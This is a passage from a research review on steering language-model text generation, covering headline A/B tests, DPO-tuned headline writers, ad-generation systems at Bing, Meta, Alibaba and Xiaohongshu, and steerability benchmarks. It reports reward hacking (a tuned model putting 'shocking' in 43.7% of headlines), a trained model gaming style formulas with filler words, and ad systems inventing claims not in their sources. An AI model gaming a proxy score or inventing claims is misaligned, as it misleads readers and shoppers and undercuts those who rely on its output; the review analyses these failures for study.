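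The assumption may also be realistic when an automatic system wrote the texts and the company recorded all its inputs. Texts for the same context then differ only because of the system's random choices. The assumption is less safe if employees picked their favourites from several drafts. It would often fail for titles written by hosts, who know things about their properties that the listing doesn't mention. A host with a beautiful view might write a more enthusiastic title and also get more bookings because the view appears in the photographs. If the records contain only the written description, PolicyLift would attribute the extra bookings to the enthusiastic title.

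Even with complete records, PolicyLift can only choose among the kinds of text that the old system already writes, and it doesn't look for the best text within a strategy. These tests used simulated rewards, and Schweisthal and colleagues leave A/B tests with real readers to future work.

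## Randomised headline tests and live advertising systems

Random assignment removes the confounding by audience and date that distorts ordinary click records. But an A/B test compares whole headlines, so it doesn't show which words made the difference, and a model that learns from the winners may copy words that didn't help.

### What a headline test measures

Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each story, picked the most promising and showed each to an equal share of readers. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports the results for a story about gas drilling. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. A headline that called Yoko Ono the only thing standing between New York and catastrophe got 34 clicks from 2,734 views. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the second headline was very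 probably more attractive.

That headline names a celebrity (Yoko Ono), predicts a disaster and makes readers curious about how the two are connected. Any of these features could have caused the extra clicks. Thousands of tests would separate their effects if editors combined such features at random, but editors don't. If they tend to use alarming words in headlines that also arouse curiosity, the alarming words will look effective even if only curiosity increases clicks. Assigning readers to headlines at random can't fix this, because the confounder is another feature of the text.

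Upworthy's readers also saw only the headline, sometimes with an image, before they clicked, so a misleading headline lost nothing in the test.

Many individual results are unreliable too. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) compares two headlines for a story about the death penalty. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the other 26 from 2,974. Sudhir credits the 38% higher click-through rate to framing, but with so few clicks, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if the headlines were equally effective.

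Ye and colleagues tested how well language models could pick the winning headline from the text alone. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4 was right 38% of the time, or 40% after seeing two earlier tests as examples. When the examples named the wrong winners, it still scored 39%, so it learned little from the results it was shown. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on thousands of tests, reached 47%. People who compared pairs of headlines with clearly different click-through rates did no better than guessing. Newer models may predict more accurately, but when a predictor is wrong about half the time, a generator can easily find text that scores well without attracting readers.

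LOLA therefore combines predictions with further testing. It treats a predicted click-through rate of 1% as a limited amount of earlier data, such as 10 clicks from 1,000 views. It then sends more readers to the headlines that do well, and the new results gradually outweigh the prediction. In simulations with plenty of traffic, LOLA got 4% to 5% more clicks than relying on the predictions alone. It can correct a wrong prediction about a headline, but it only chooses among existing headlines.

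### How "shocking" took over

A model that writes new headlines can also repeat a winning feature for every story. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) proposed a remedy based on explanations of why headlines succeed. A later version of the study, *From What Works to Why It Works*, uses 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. After standard fine-tuning with DPO, the share of generated headlines that contained "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also exaggerated more and used a narrower vocabulary. Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, while many rarer words disappeared.

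This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose. The tests were supposed to teach the model to write engaging headlines, but it learned to rely on a few words.

A fairly small advantage could have this effect. According to the DPO formula from the "Happy Monday" experiment, an ideal run with β set to 0.1 would raise the share from 0.7% to 43.7% if headlines with "shocking" won about 62% of their comparisons with headlines without it. With β set to 0.2, the same advantage would raise the share to only about 7%. This calculation is just an illustration, because it treats the word as the sole relevant difference between headlines. A larger β would weaken the effect, but it would also limit the useful things the model could learn.

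Even a real advantage of this size wouldn't justify using the word in almost half of all headlines. Editors presumably chose "shocking" for stories that suited it, and readers saw it only occasionally. The tests provide no evidence about how a "shocking" headline would perform on a story about a routine council meeting, or how readers would respond if they saw the word in every second headline.

### Tuning with reasons

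The remedy, knowledge-guided tuning, adds explanations to the training input:

1. A language model examines small batches of headline pairs and proposes reasons why the winners did better. For example, they may leave a question open, focus on one person or include a detail that matters to the audience.
2. The system measures how each reason affects the quality of generated headlines across the whole training set.
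3. A search through combinations of reasons finds the set that works best.
4. The generator trains on the test results with this set of reasons as part of its input.

β limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and the reasons influence the direction. This is almost the reverse of inoculation prompting, where the training prompt describes a pattern the model should not learn.

Human raters preferred the headlines from knowledge-guided tuning 38% of the time and those from standard tuning 31.5% of the time. The rest were presumably ties, so knowledge-guided tuning won about 55% of the comparisons in which raters had a preference. The improvement is modest but too large to be due to chance. Knowledge-guided tuning also reduced clickbait and exaggeration and preserved more of the vocabulary, although the training did not directly target any of these.

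*From What Works to Why It Works* compares several alternatives, including advice from human experts, reasons that a language model supplied without seeing the test results, and a direct penalty for clickbait. None improved every measure. Knowledge-guided tuning helped most when there were few tests to learn from, which makes sense because a general reason can partly replace missing examples.

However, the second step includes no new experiment with readers. A reason can help a model write better headlines without having caused the original clicks. And if the quality measure is biased towards certain phrases, a reason that encourages those phrases could score well. The human ratings reduce this concern, but a preference between two headlines doesn't show which would get more clicks or whether either is true to its article.

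### Steering away from clickbait

Another approach steers the language model's output during generation without changing the model. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) treats clickbait as an exaggerated use of legitimate techniques. For example, a headline can arouse interest by leaving out a detail, but it becomes clickbait if it leaves out the main fact.

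Their system uses two classifiers to assess each possible next word together with the headline so far. One estimates the probability that the headline is clickbait, and the other looks for ten techniques, such as withholding information or asking a provocative question. Each word then gets the score

log p + λ_pos S_pos − λ_neg S_cb,

where p is the language model's own probability for the word, S_pos measures the requested techniques, and S_cb is the estimated probability of clickbait. The two λ values set how much each classifier counts.

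With λ_neg set to 1, as in the published examples, the penalty is fairly mild. Suppose the language model assigns two words equal probability, but the first classifier gives the headline a clickbait probability of 1 with one word and 0 with the other. The clickbait word would still be 37% as likely as the other.

To train the classifiers, Aperstein and colleagues took neutral Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each one as clickbait using up to three of the techniques. The clickbait classifier separated the rewrites from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, but it may partly have learned to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's style from Reuters' style.

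The labelling also introduced a correlation between techniques and clickbait into the training data, because every headline labelled with a technique was clickbait and every neutral headline was labelled as having none. The second classifier therefore had no labelled examples of headlines that evoke curiosity without being clickbait. When a user requests curiosity, this classifier may push the text towards clickbait while the other pushes it back.

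The published rewrites are mixed in quality. One original headline was "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says." Without the clickbait penalty, the system wrote "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" With the penalty, it wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The second rewrite omits the amount and hints at a problem that the original doesn't mention. Aperstein and colleagues consider the penalised headlines more restrained, but they leave human ratings and tests with readers to future work.

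This approach lets an editor change the penalty for each headline without retraining anything. Knowledge-guided tuning lacks that flexibility, but it doesn't require anyone to define clickbait in advance, and there is better evidence that it works.

### Several ads for the same page

Search advertisers, by contrast, want control because the best ad for a web page depends on what each person searched for, as with the ads for truck engines.

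Golobokov and colleagues describe DeepGen, a Bing system that writes ad titles and descriptions in advance, using different appeals, and removes near-duplicates. When somebody searches, it assembles an ad from them, using another model to choose each piece by estimating how likely the finished ad is to win the auction for advertising space.

DIVER, a system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, matches ads to people instead of searches. In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it to write 30 headlines for each ad and show each user the one closest to their profile. The headlines for a garden fence include one for fitness fans about the workout they would get from installing it, and another about the look of the teak panels.

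Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained Alibaba's *CREATER*, which also uses control codes, to turn a customer review into an ad about a given aspect of the product, such as taste. Editors had written two ads for each review and aspect, and A/B tests had shown which got more clicks. Because both ads were about the same aspect, the choice of aspect couldn't explain the difference in clicks.

Meta's AdLlama has no such codes. It rewrites an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser decides which versions to use. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama's reward model on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text. They attribute differences in clicks within each pair to the wording. But the Facebook tool that supplied the data automatically favours versions that do well, and it may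 show different versions to different people. If so, some of the confounding by audience that random assignment would remove may remain.

### Results with real users

All four companies tested their systems on live traffic. The percentages in the table are relative changes, so a rise from 3.0% to 3.3% counts as a 10% increase.

| System | Compared with | Click-through rate | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
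| DeepGen | Text extracted from the web page | +13.28% | Revenue per 1,000 results pages +24.87% |
| CREATER | Advertisers' own texts | +6.9% | Cost per click −6.1% |
| DIVER | A base model | +1.4% | Value to advertisers +4.0% |
| AdLlama | A model trained to imitate selected ads | +6.7% | Ad versions created +18.5% |

The figures can't be used to rank the systems because each company compared its system with a different baseline. Extracted phrases are easier to improve on than ads that a language model has already written. The tests also varied in size and length. DeepGen's ran for five days on 5% of Bing's traffic, CREATER's for a week with more than 12,000 advertisers, and AdLlama's for ten weeks with 34,849 advertisers.

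AdLlama's result is also rather uncertain. Its reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%.

The results also do not show which part of a system produced the gain. DeepGen replaced extraction with several generators, a new selection method and assembly at search time, all at once, so its control codes may have contributed a lot or very little. Advertisers with AdLlama created about 19.9 ad versions on average, compared with 16.8 for those with the older model. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that do best, so more versions could increase clicks even if the average text were no better.

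Golobokov and colleagues separately tested the effect of assembling ads for each search instead of in advance. Revenue rose by 10.65%, mainly because Bing showed 14.43% more ads per page. The click-through rate barely changed (−0.19%). Tailoring the ads to the search apparently helped them win auctions without making them more attractive to users. But some of the additional ads may have appeared for searches they suited less well, which could hide an improvement in the others.

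### What clicks leave out

A higher click-through rate does not show that a model wrote the requested appeals. Suppose a system uses control codes to request equal numbers of price ads and location ads for a hotel. Half of searchers care about price and half about location. Searchers click on 4% of ads that match their interest and 2% of ads that don't. If the model follows both codes and the system matches each ad to the search, the click-through rate is 4%. If the model writes about price under both codes, the rate is 3%.

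If everyone instead prefers ads about price and the system shows the two kinds of ad equally often, a model that follows its instructions would get a click rate of 3%, and the one that doesn't would get 4%. The same failure of control can therefore lower or raise the number of clicks. To detect it, a company has to check the ads themselves, as the judges did in Chai and colleagues' study.

Clicks are also only a proxy for what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues note that this is usually a purchase, but that purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Users who saw DeepGen's text returned to the results page within 20 seconds of clicking on an ad 5.27% more often, in relative terms, than users who saw the extracted text. Golobokov and colleagues treat such quick returns as a sign of dissatisfaction and suggest that the extracted text may have been more accurate.

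Training for clicks can make the text worse. AdLlama's reward model predicted the better ad in about 57% of new pairs, so its scores were a weak guide. During training, AdLlama tended to write ads that were too long, so Jiang and colleagues added a length penalty. Its reward kept rising with further training, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose a version from before this decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgements.

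DIVER's training includes broader safeguards, since predicted clicks are only one of five equally weighted parts of its reward. The others include faithfulness to the ad's content and variety among the headlines. Without the reward for variety, the share of predefined styles that the headlines covered fell from 63% to 49%. But a quarter of these styles involve exaggeration, so covering more of them does not always make the headlines better.

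An early DeepGen model generated ads for free shipping and discounts that the web pages did not offer. Golobokov and colleagues removed suspect phrases from the training data and the output, which raised the share of ads supported by their web pages from 91.1% to 97.0%. The share for the advertisers' own ads was 92.7%, so a model that imitated them perfectly would still have made some unsupported claims.

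CREATER's most attractive phrases could be invented too. One review praised some fruit as fresh, sweet and well priced. When asked for an ad about taste, the system added that the portions were large and the fruit quenched thirst, which the review did not mention. Wei and colleagues present this ad as more appealing than those from other methods, though they acknowledge elsewhere that CREATER's texts are not always faithful to their source. A shopper who sees only the ad cannot tell that these claims were invented, and may well click on it.

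## Tests of large language models that take instructions in plain words

The earlier tests used a fixed list of control codes, and researchers knew which examples each model had learned them from. People can ask a general-purpose language model for anything in any wording, and its developers rarely publish their training data. Researchers therefore can't tell which requests match the training examples. They can only ask for combinations of attributes that are probably rare and check whether the model does worse on them.

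### Scoring a rewrite in four dimensions

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow requests to rewrite a text. It sampled the possible requests evenly so that rare combinations would count as much as common ones. Users often want a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter, so a test based on ordinary chat logs would contain few requests for the rarer combination.

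They describe each text by four numbers, all calculated by fixed rules:

- Reading difficulty is a US school grade, equal to 0.39 times the words per sentence plus 11.8 times the syllables per word, minus 15.59.
- Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Vocabulary diversity measures how long a text can continue, on average, before it repeats too many words.
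- Length is the number of words.

Each measure is rescaled so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of values in a collection of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. For length, 0 means 78 words and 1 means 1,509.

The main test has 64 source texts with 32 requests each, or 2,048 in total. Each request changes three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7. The prompt might ask for a longer and more formal text with less diverse language, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. It also tells the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounds unnatural.

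If s is the position of the source text on these scales, t the requested position and o the position of the output, the steering error is the straight-line distance between t and o. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = |part of (t − o) along the requested direction| / |t − s|

side-effect score = |part of (t − o) at right angles to that direction| / |o − s|

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.4 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The output has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The increase in difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality has also risen by 0.3. The text has moved a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.36, or 0.83. The steering error is 0.32. In their test, Chang and colleagues first sorted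 the changes into the steps that the prompt can express, such as "slightly more".

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama model in the test, and 0.429 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Choosing the four levels at random gave 0.770. Returning every text unchanged, a more demanding baseline, would give roughly 0.67, judging by the size of the requested changes. The models did better than that but remained far from the targets.

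Larger models were better at making changes of the right size. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The side-effect score improved much less, and the best median, from Llama-3.3-70B, was still 0.718.

However, this score also rises when a model misses a requested attribute. If a user asks for a text to be 0.3 longer and 0.3 more formal, and the model only makes it 0.3 longer, the side-effect score is 0.71 even though no other attribute changed. Every request in the main test involves three attributes, so the 0.718 combines missed attributes with true side effects. For comparison, a change in a random direction would typically score about 0.91.

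### Opposite changes in difficulty and formality

True side effects are easier to see when the request names only one of two attributes. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make texts harder to read without mentioning formality, the texts also tended to become more formal.

This tendency also affected requests that named both attributes. The model's steering error was 0.404 when the two were supposed to change in the same direction and 0.535 when they were supposed to move in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. This difference is the closest counterpart in large models to the gap between factual and counterfactual requests for headlines.

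One printed example suggests that the link between formality and reading difficulty comes partly from English itself. Llama-3.1-8B was asked to make an informal Reddit post more formal but easier to read. It replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence about "the individual in question". Replacing pronouns with nouns made the text more formal, but the nouns were longer, and the average number of syllables per word rose from 1.1 to 1.7. That increase alone adds seven school grades to the reading difficulty.

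A writer can avoid this conflict by using shorter sentences. After further training, the same model cut its average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which slightly more than offset its longer words. Opposite changes are therefore possible but harder, probably for people too. Without results from human writers, it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.404 and 0.535 reflects a flaw in the model.

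### Better prompts, more attempts and further training

Chang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding concrete advice on how to make the changes and dropping the warning not to change anything else reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The side-effect score stayed high with every prompt they tried.

Best-of-N sampling has the model write N versions and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, this small model reached an error of 0.404 and a side-effect score of 0.673, both better than any model in the test achieved with a single attempt. The model can therefore write better versions but seldom does. Each doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031, so improving the output this way takes a lot of computation. The method also requires a way to measure the attributes, and this test used the same rules to pick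 the best version and to score it.

Reinforcement learning brought a larger improvement. Chang and colleagues limited this experiment to reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one at a time. The table shows average results for 1,024 requests about texts the model had not trained on.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
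| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to make the requested change | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to avoid other changes | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

An unchanged text has a miscalibration of 1, so the model's rewrites before training were, on average, hardly closer to the requested level than the original. In 135 cases it copied the source. Its low side-effect score therefore does not show good control. Training on the whole steering error ended the copying and cut the error by 60%, while the side-effect score stayed about the same.

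Rewarding only the requested change more than doubled the side-effect score. Something similar happened in the experiment with planted correlations in Yelp reviews, where steering more strongly toward the right sentiment also produced more text about restaurants.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests that named both attributes, which it had not seen in training. Before training, the side-effect score was 0.114 higher for opposite changes than for matching ones. Afterwards, the difference was 0.005. They interpret this as more independent control of the two attributes, but the difference shrank mainly because the score for matching changes got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for opposite changes barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

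The trained model also learned to satisfy the formulas in odd ways. When asked to make a news story about a talent-show judge much more informal, it filled the text with words such as "like" and "totally". The formula treats these as adverbs or interjections, so the formality score fell sharply. The fillers also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the calculated reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6. This increase counts as a side effect, but few readers would find the chatty version harder to understand.

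### Two qualities at once

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can control one quality while the user also asks for another. It uses GPT-4.1 as a judge because rules can't measure qualities such as humour. It pairs humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because earlier research treats the two qualities in each pair as distinct.

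For each of 75 inputs per task, a model wrote five texts at requested levels from 0 to 4, for example of humour. The judge compared the texts in pairs and chose the funnier one. It compared each pair in both orders because, in a trial where it ranked all five texts at once, it too often put the first one last. The score is the rank correlation between the requested order and the judge's order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With five texts, one swap between neighbours gives 0.9, and two separate swaps give 0.8.

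Labroo and colleagues then added the second quality to the prompt, at the same level for all five texts or at a random level for each. The table shows the correlation for the first quality alone, with the second at a fixed level, and with the second at a random level.

| Quality (and second quality), task | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness), structured text | 0.73 / 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
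| Formality (assertiveness), structured text | 0.80 / 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Formality (assertiveness), stories | 0.93 / 0.77 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Clarity (politeness), stories | 0.45 / −0.01 / −0.07 | 0.92 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.74 / 0.64 |

In structured text, meaning descriptions written from a set of data, a second request with random levels nearly eliminated Llama-11B's control of humour, while Qwen-14B's fell from 0.90 to 0.81, about one more swap between neighbours. Gemma-12B was almost as reliable as Qwen-14B in most tests but lost most of its control of clarity in stories. In arguments, Llama-11B couldn't control clarity even when it was the only request (−0.02).

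A learned link between humour and persuasiveness doesn't readily explain the results when the level of persuasiveness is fixed. If all five texts should be equally persuasive, such a link should do little to disrupt their order of humour. Yet most of Llama-11B's decline, from 0.73 to 0.31, had already occurred in this condition. The model may be poor at following two instructions at once. A second instruction unrelated to humour or persuasiveness would test this.

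Some combinations also make little sense. An argument with no persuasiveness is close to a contradiction, and when Llama-11B wrote arguments, its control of humour was 0.32 with persuasiveness at zero, compared with 0.60 at the highest level. Similarly, Gemma-12B controlled assertiveness in structured text fairly well at the highest level of formality (0.86) but poorly at the lowest (0.28).

The judge's own errors might explain part of the difference between fixed and random levels. If it tends to judge persuasive texts as less funny, it will misorder texts whose persuasiveness varies. Labroo and colleagues found that its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human participants.

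All the generators in that study had at most 14 billion parameters, but GPT-4 also struggled with two attributes in a test by Zhu and colleagues. It produced the requested sentiment 91.6% of the time and the requested topic 93.5% of the time, but both together only 70.2% of the time. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the last figure would be about 86%. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on examples written by GPT-4, about 10,000 per task, raised its success rate at producing both together from 62.4% to 73.6%. This is higher than GPT-4's own rate, so the fine-tuned model may partly have learned what the benchmark's classifiers accept.

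Interference occurs with plain-language requests and also with methods that steer a model by changing its internal activity. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that earlier steering methods often strengthened one trait while weakening another.

### Penalising unrequested changes

One remedy is to measure the other attributes after each rewrite and correct any that have changed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, built such a system on Llama 2, with classifiers for emotions, styles, tones, topics and toxicity. To write the first draft, it combines the word probabilities of several versions of the model, each trained on one attribute. It then has the model revise the draft in stages, aiming for a low value of

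E = Σ_i α_i |C_i(y) − T_i| + Σ_j β_j |C_j(y) − C_j(y_prev)|.

Here C_i(y) is a classifier's score for attribute i in the new text y, and T_i is the requested level. The first sum grows when requested attributes miss their targets, and the second grows when the other attributes differ from their levels in the previous version, y_prev. The weights α and β set how much each attribute counts. After each revision, a language model turns the largest deviations into a new instruction, for example to increase humour slightly but keep the theme of courage.

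Li and colleagues tested a conflicting pair of requests (fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0) and an overlapping pair (romance and love, both at 0.7). In their system's stories, the scores of the other attributes changed by 0.16 and 0.18 on average, compared with 0.25 and 0.29 for ordinary prompting. On the same collection of stories, removing the penalty reduced accuracy on the requested attributes from 90.4% to 78.5%, so preventing unwanted changes seems to help with the requested ones too.

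But the penalty compares each version only with the one before it, so if the first draft already contains a side effect, the penalty helps to preserve it. The system also can't detect changes in attributes for which it has no classifier. Fear and joy are hard to combine because of what they mean, so trouble with this pair is weak evidence about spurious correlations.

### Instructions that go against training habits

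*Inverse IFEval* tests stronger models on instructions that reverse conventions, such as neat formatting and correct spelling, that its builders found in widely used fine-tuning datasets. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, written without separate paragraphs or a list. Another requires the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

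The next table gives scores out of 100 on the English questions, overall and for three of the eight types.

| Model | Overall | Unusual formatting | Deliberate flaws | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 76 | 68 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 74 | 73 | 84 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 67 | 47 | 84 | 90 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54 | 58 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 31 |
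| Qwen3-235B (non-thinking) | 40 | 22 | 36 | 22 |

Reasoning models did much better than comparable models that answer directly. A model that first writes down what the user wants may be less likely to revert to its usual style.

The overall scores are harder to interpret, because one of the eight types contains no unusual instruction. In one of its questions, a factory's two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day. The four answers offered for the total after 20 days range from 1,516 to 1,519, but the correct total is 1,520. A good response points this out without being asked. On this type, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 6 and the non-thinking version 35, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

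The best evidence that training habits matter is a comparison with IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions that a program can check. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B ranked fifth of 15 models on IFEval and last on the inverse version, so a general inability to follow instructions can't explain its failures on the inverse test. But the inverse test's builders inferred the habits from public datasets and their own experience with annotation, not from these models' training data.

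### How current the results are

The newest models in Chang and colleagues' study date from April 2025, more than a year and a half before the leading models of late 2026. Chang and colleagues found similar side effects in two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, but report them separately because they often refused or stopped partway through. Labroo and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, and C3TG is based on Llama 2, which is from 2023. GPT-5, among the newest models in *Inverse IFEval*, came out in August 2025. All these results could overstate the problem in current models.

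*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-pro, but tests a different skill, the ability to follow instructions in a prompt to hide a pattern in text so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-written. The detector separated marked from unmarked texts fairly well for all 14 models with the easiest of three kinds of pattern (AUC of at least 0.83), but no model exceeded 0.66 with the hardest.

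With the third kind of pattern, a detector set to flag 1% of ordinary texts by mistake found more than 94% of the marked texts by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but 55% of those by GPT-5.4 and 26% of those by DeepSeek-v4-pro. Texts written with the hardest pattern still read well, but only because the models had barely applied it. Good models can therefore still fail to follow an unusual writing constraint, though training data would not link these patterns to a subject or style as it would everyday attributes.

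### Is a learned correlation to blame?

None of these studies examined the training data of the models they tested. The failures could come from correlations learned in training, or from genuine conflicts between attributes, the difficulty of following several instructions at once, vague prompts or measurement errors.

Vague prompts matter in Chang and colleagues' test because of how they defined the steps. On their scale, "longer" means 286 to 716 additional words. Expanding a 200-word story to 300 words counts only as "slightly longer", even though the story grows by 50%. They accept that such misunderstandings cause some of the miscalibration. These misunderstandings can also raise the side-effect score if the model misjudges one requested change more than another.

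To check their measures, Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare original texts with their rewrites. Its judgments matched the formulas in 73% of comparisons for reading difficulty and formality, 67% for vocabulary and 84% for length, against 50% for guessing. Word counts are exact, so at least some of the disagreement about length must come from the model's errors. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that the other formulas are wrong, but it is unclear how many of the measured side effects a reader would notice.

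Chang and colleagues also tested whether the link between attributes comes from the source texts or from the model. They used all the rewrites from the best-of-128 experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. For each attribute, they estimated how much the source text and the request could explain its level in the rewrite, and checked whether the unexplained parts were correlated across attributes.

Several pairs of attributes were positively correlated in the source texts, but many of these correlations were reversed in the unexplained parts. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model changes the links between attributes in ways that the source and the request do not account for, so the side effects probably do not simply carry over from the source texts. If the model had only absorbed the correlations of ordinary prose, the unexplained parts should tend to be correlated in the same direction as real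 texts. The reversals suggest that some links have another origin, such as instruction tuning or the mechanics of rewriting. The test covers one small model, and its source texts may differ from the model's training data.

The headline task could distinguish a learned correlation from a genuine conflict between requirements. Some news outlets usually write long headlines and others short ones, but an outlet's name doesn't make a short headline harder to write. Researchers could give a current model the same article under different outlets' names and ask each time for a headline under 55 characters. If the model exceeded the limit more often under the names of outlets that favour long headlines, a vague request or a difficult article couldn't explain the difference.
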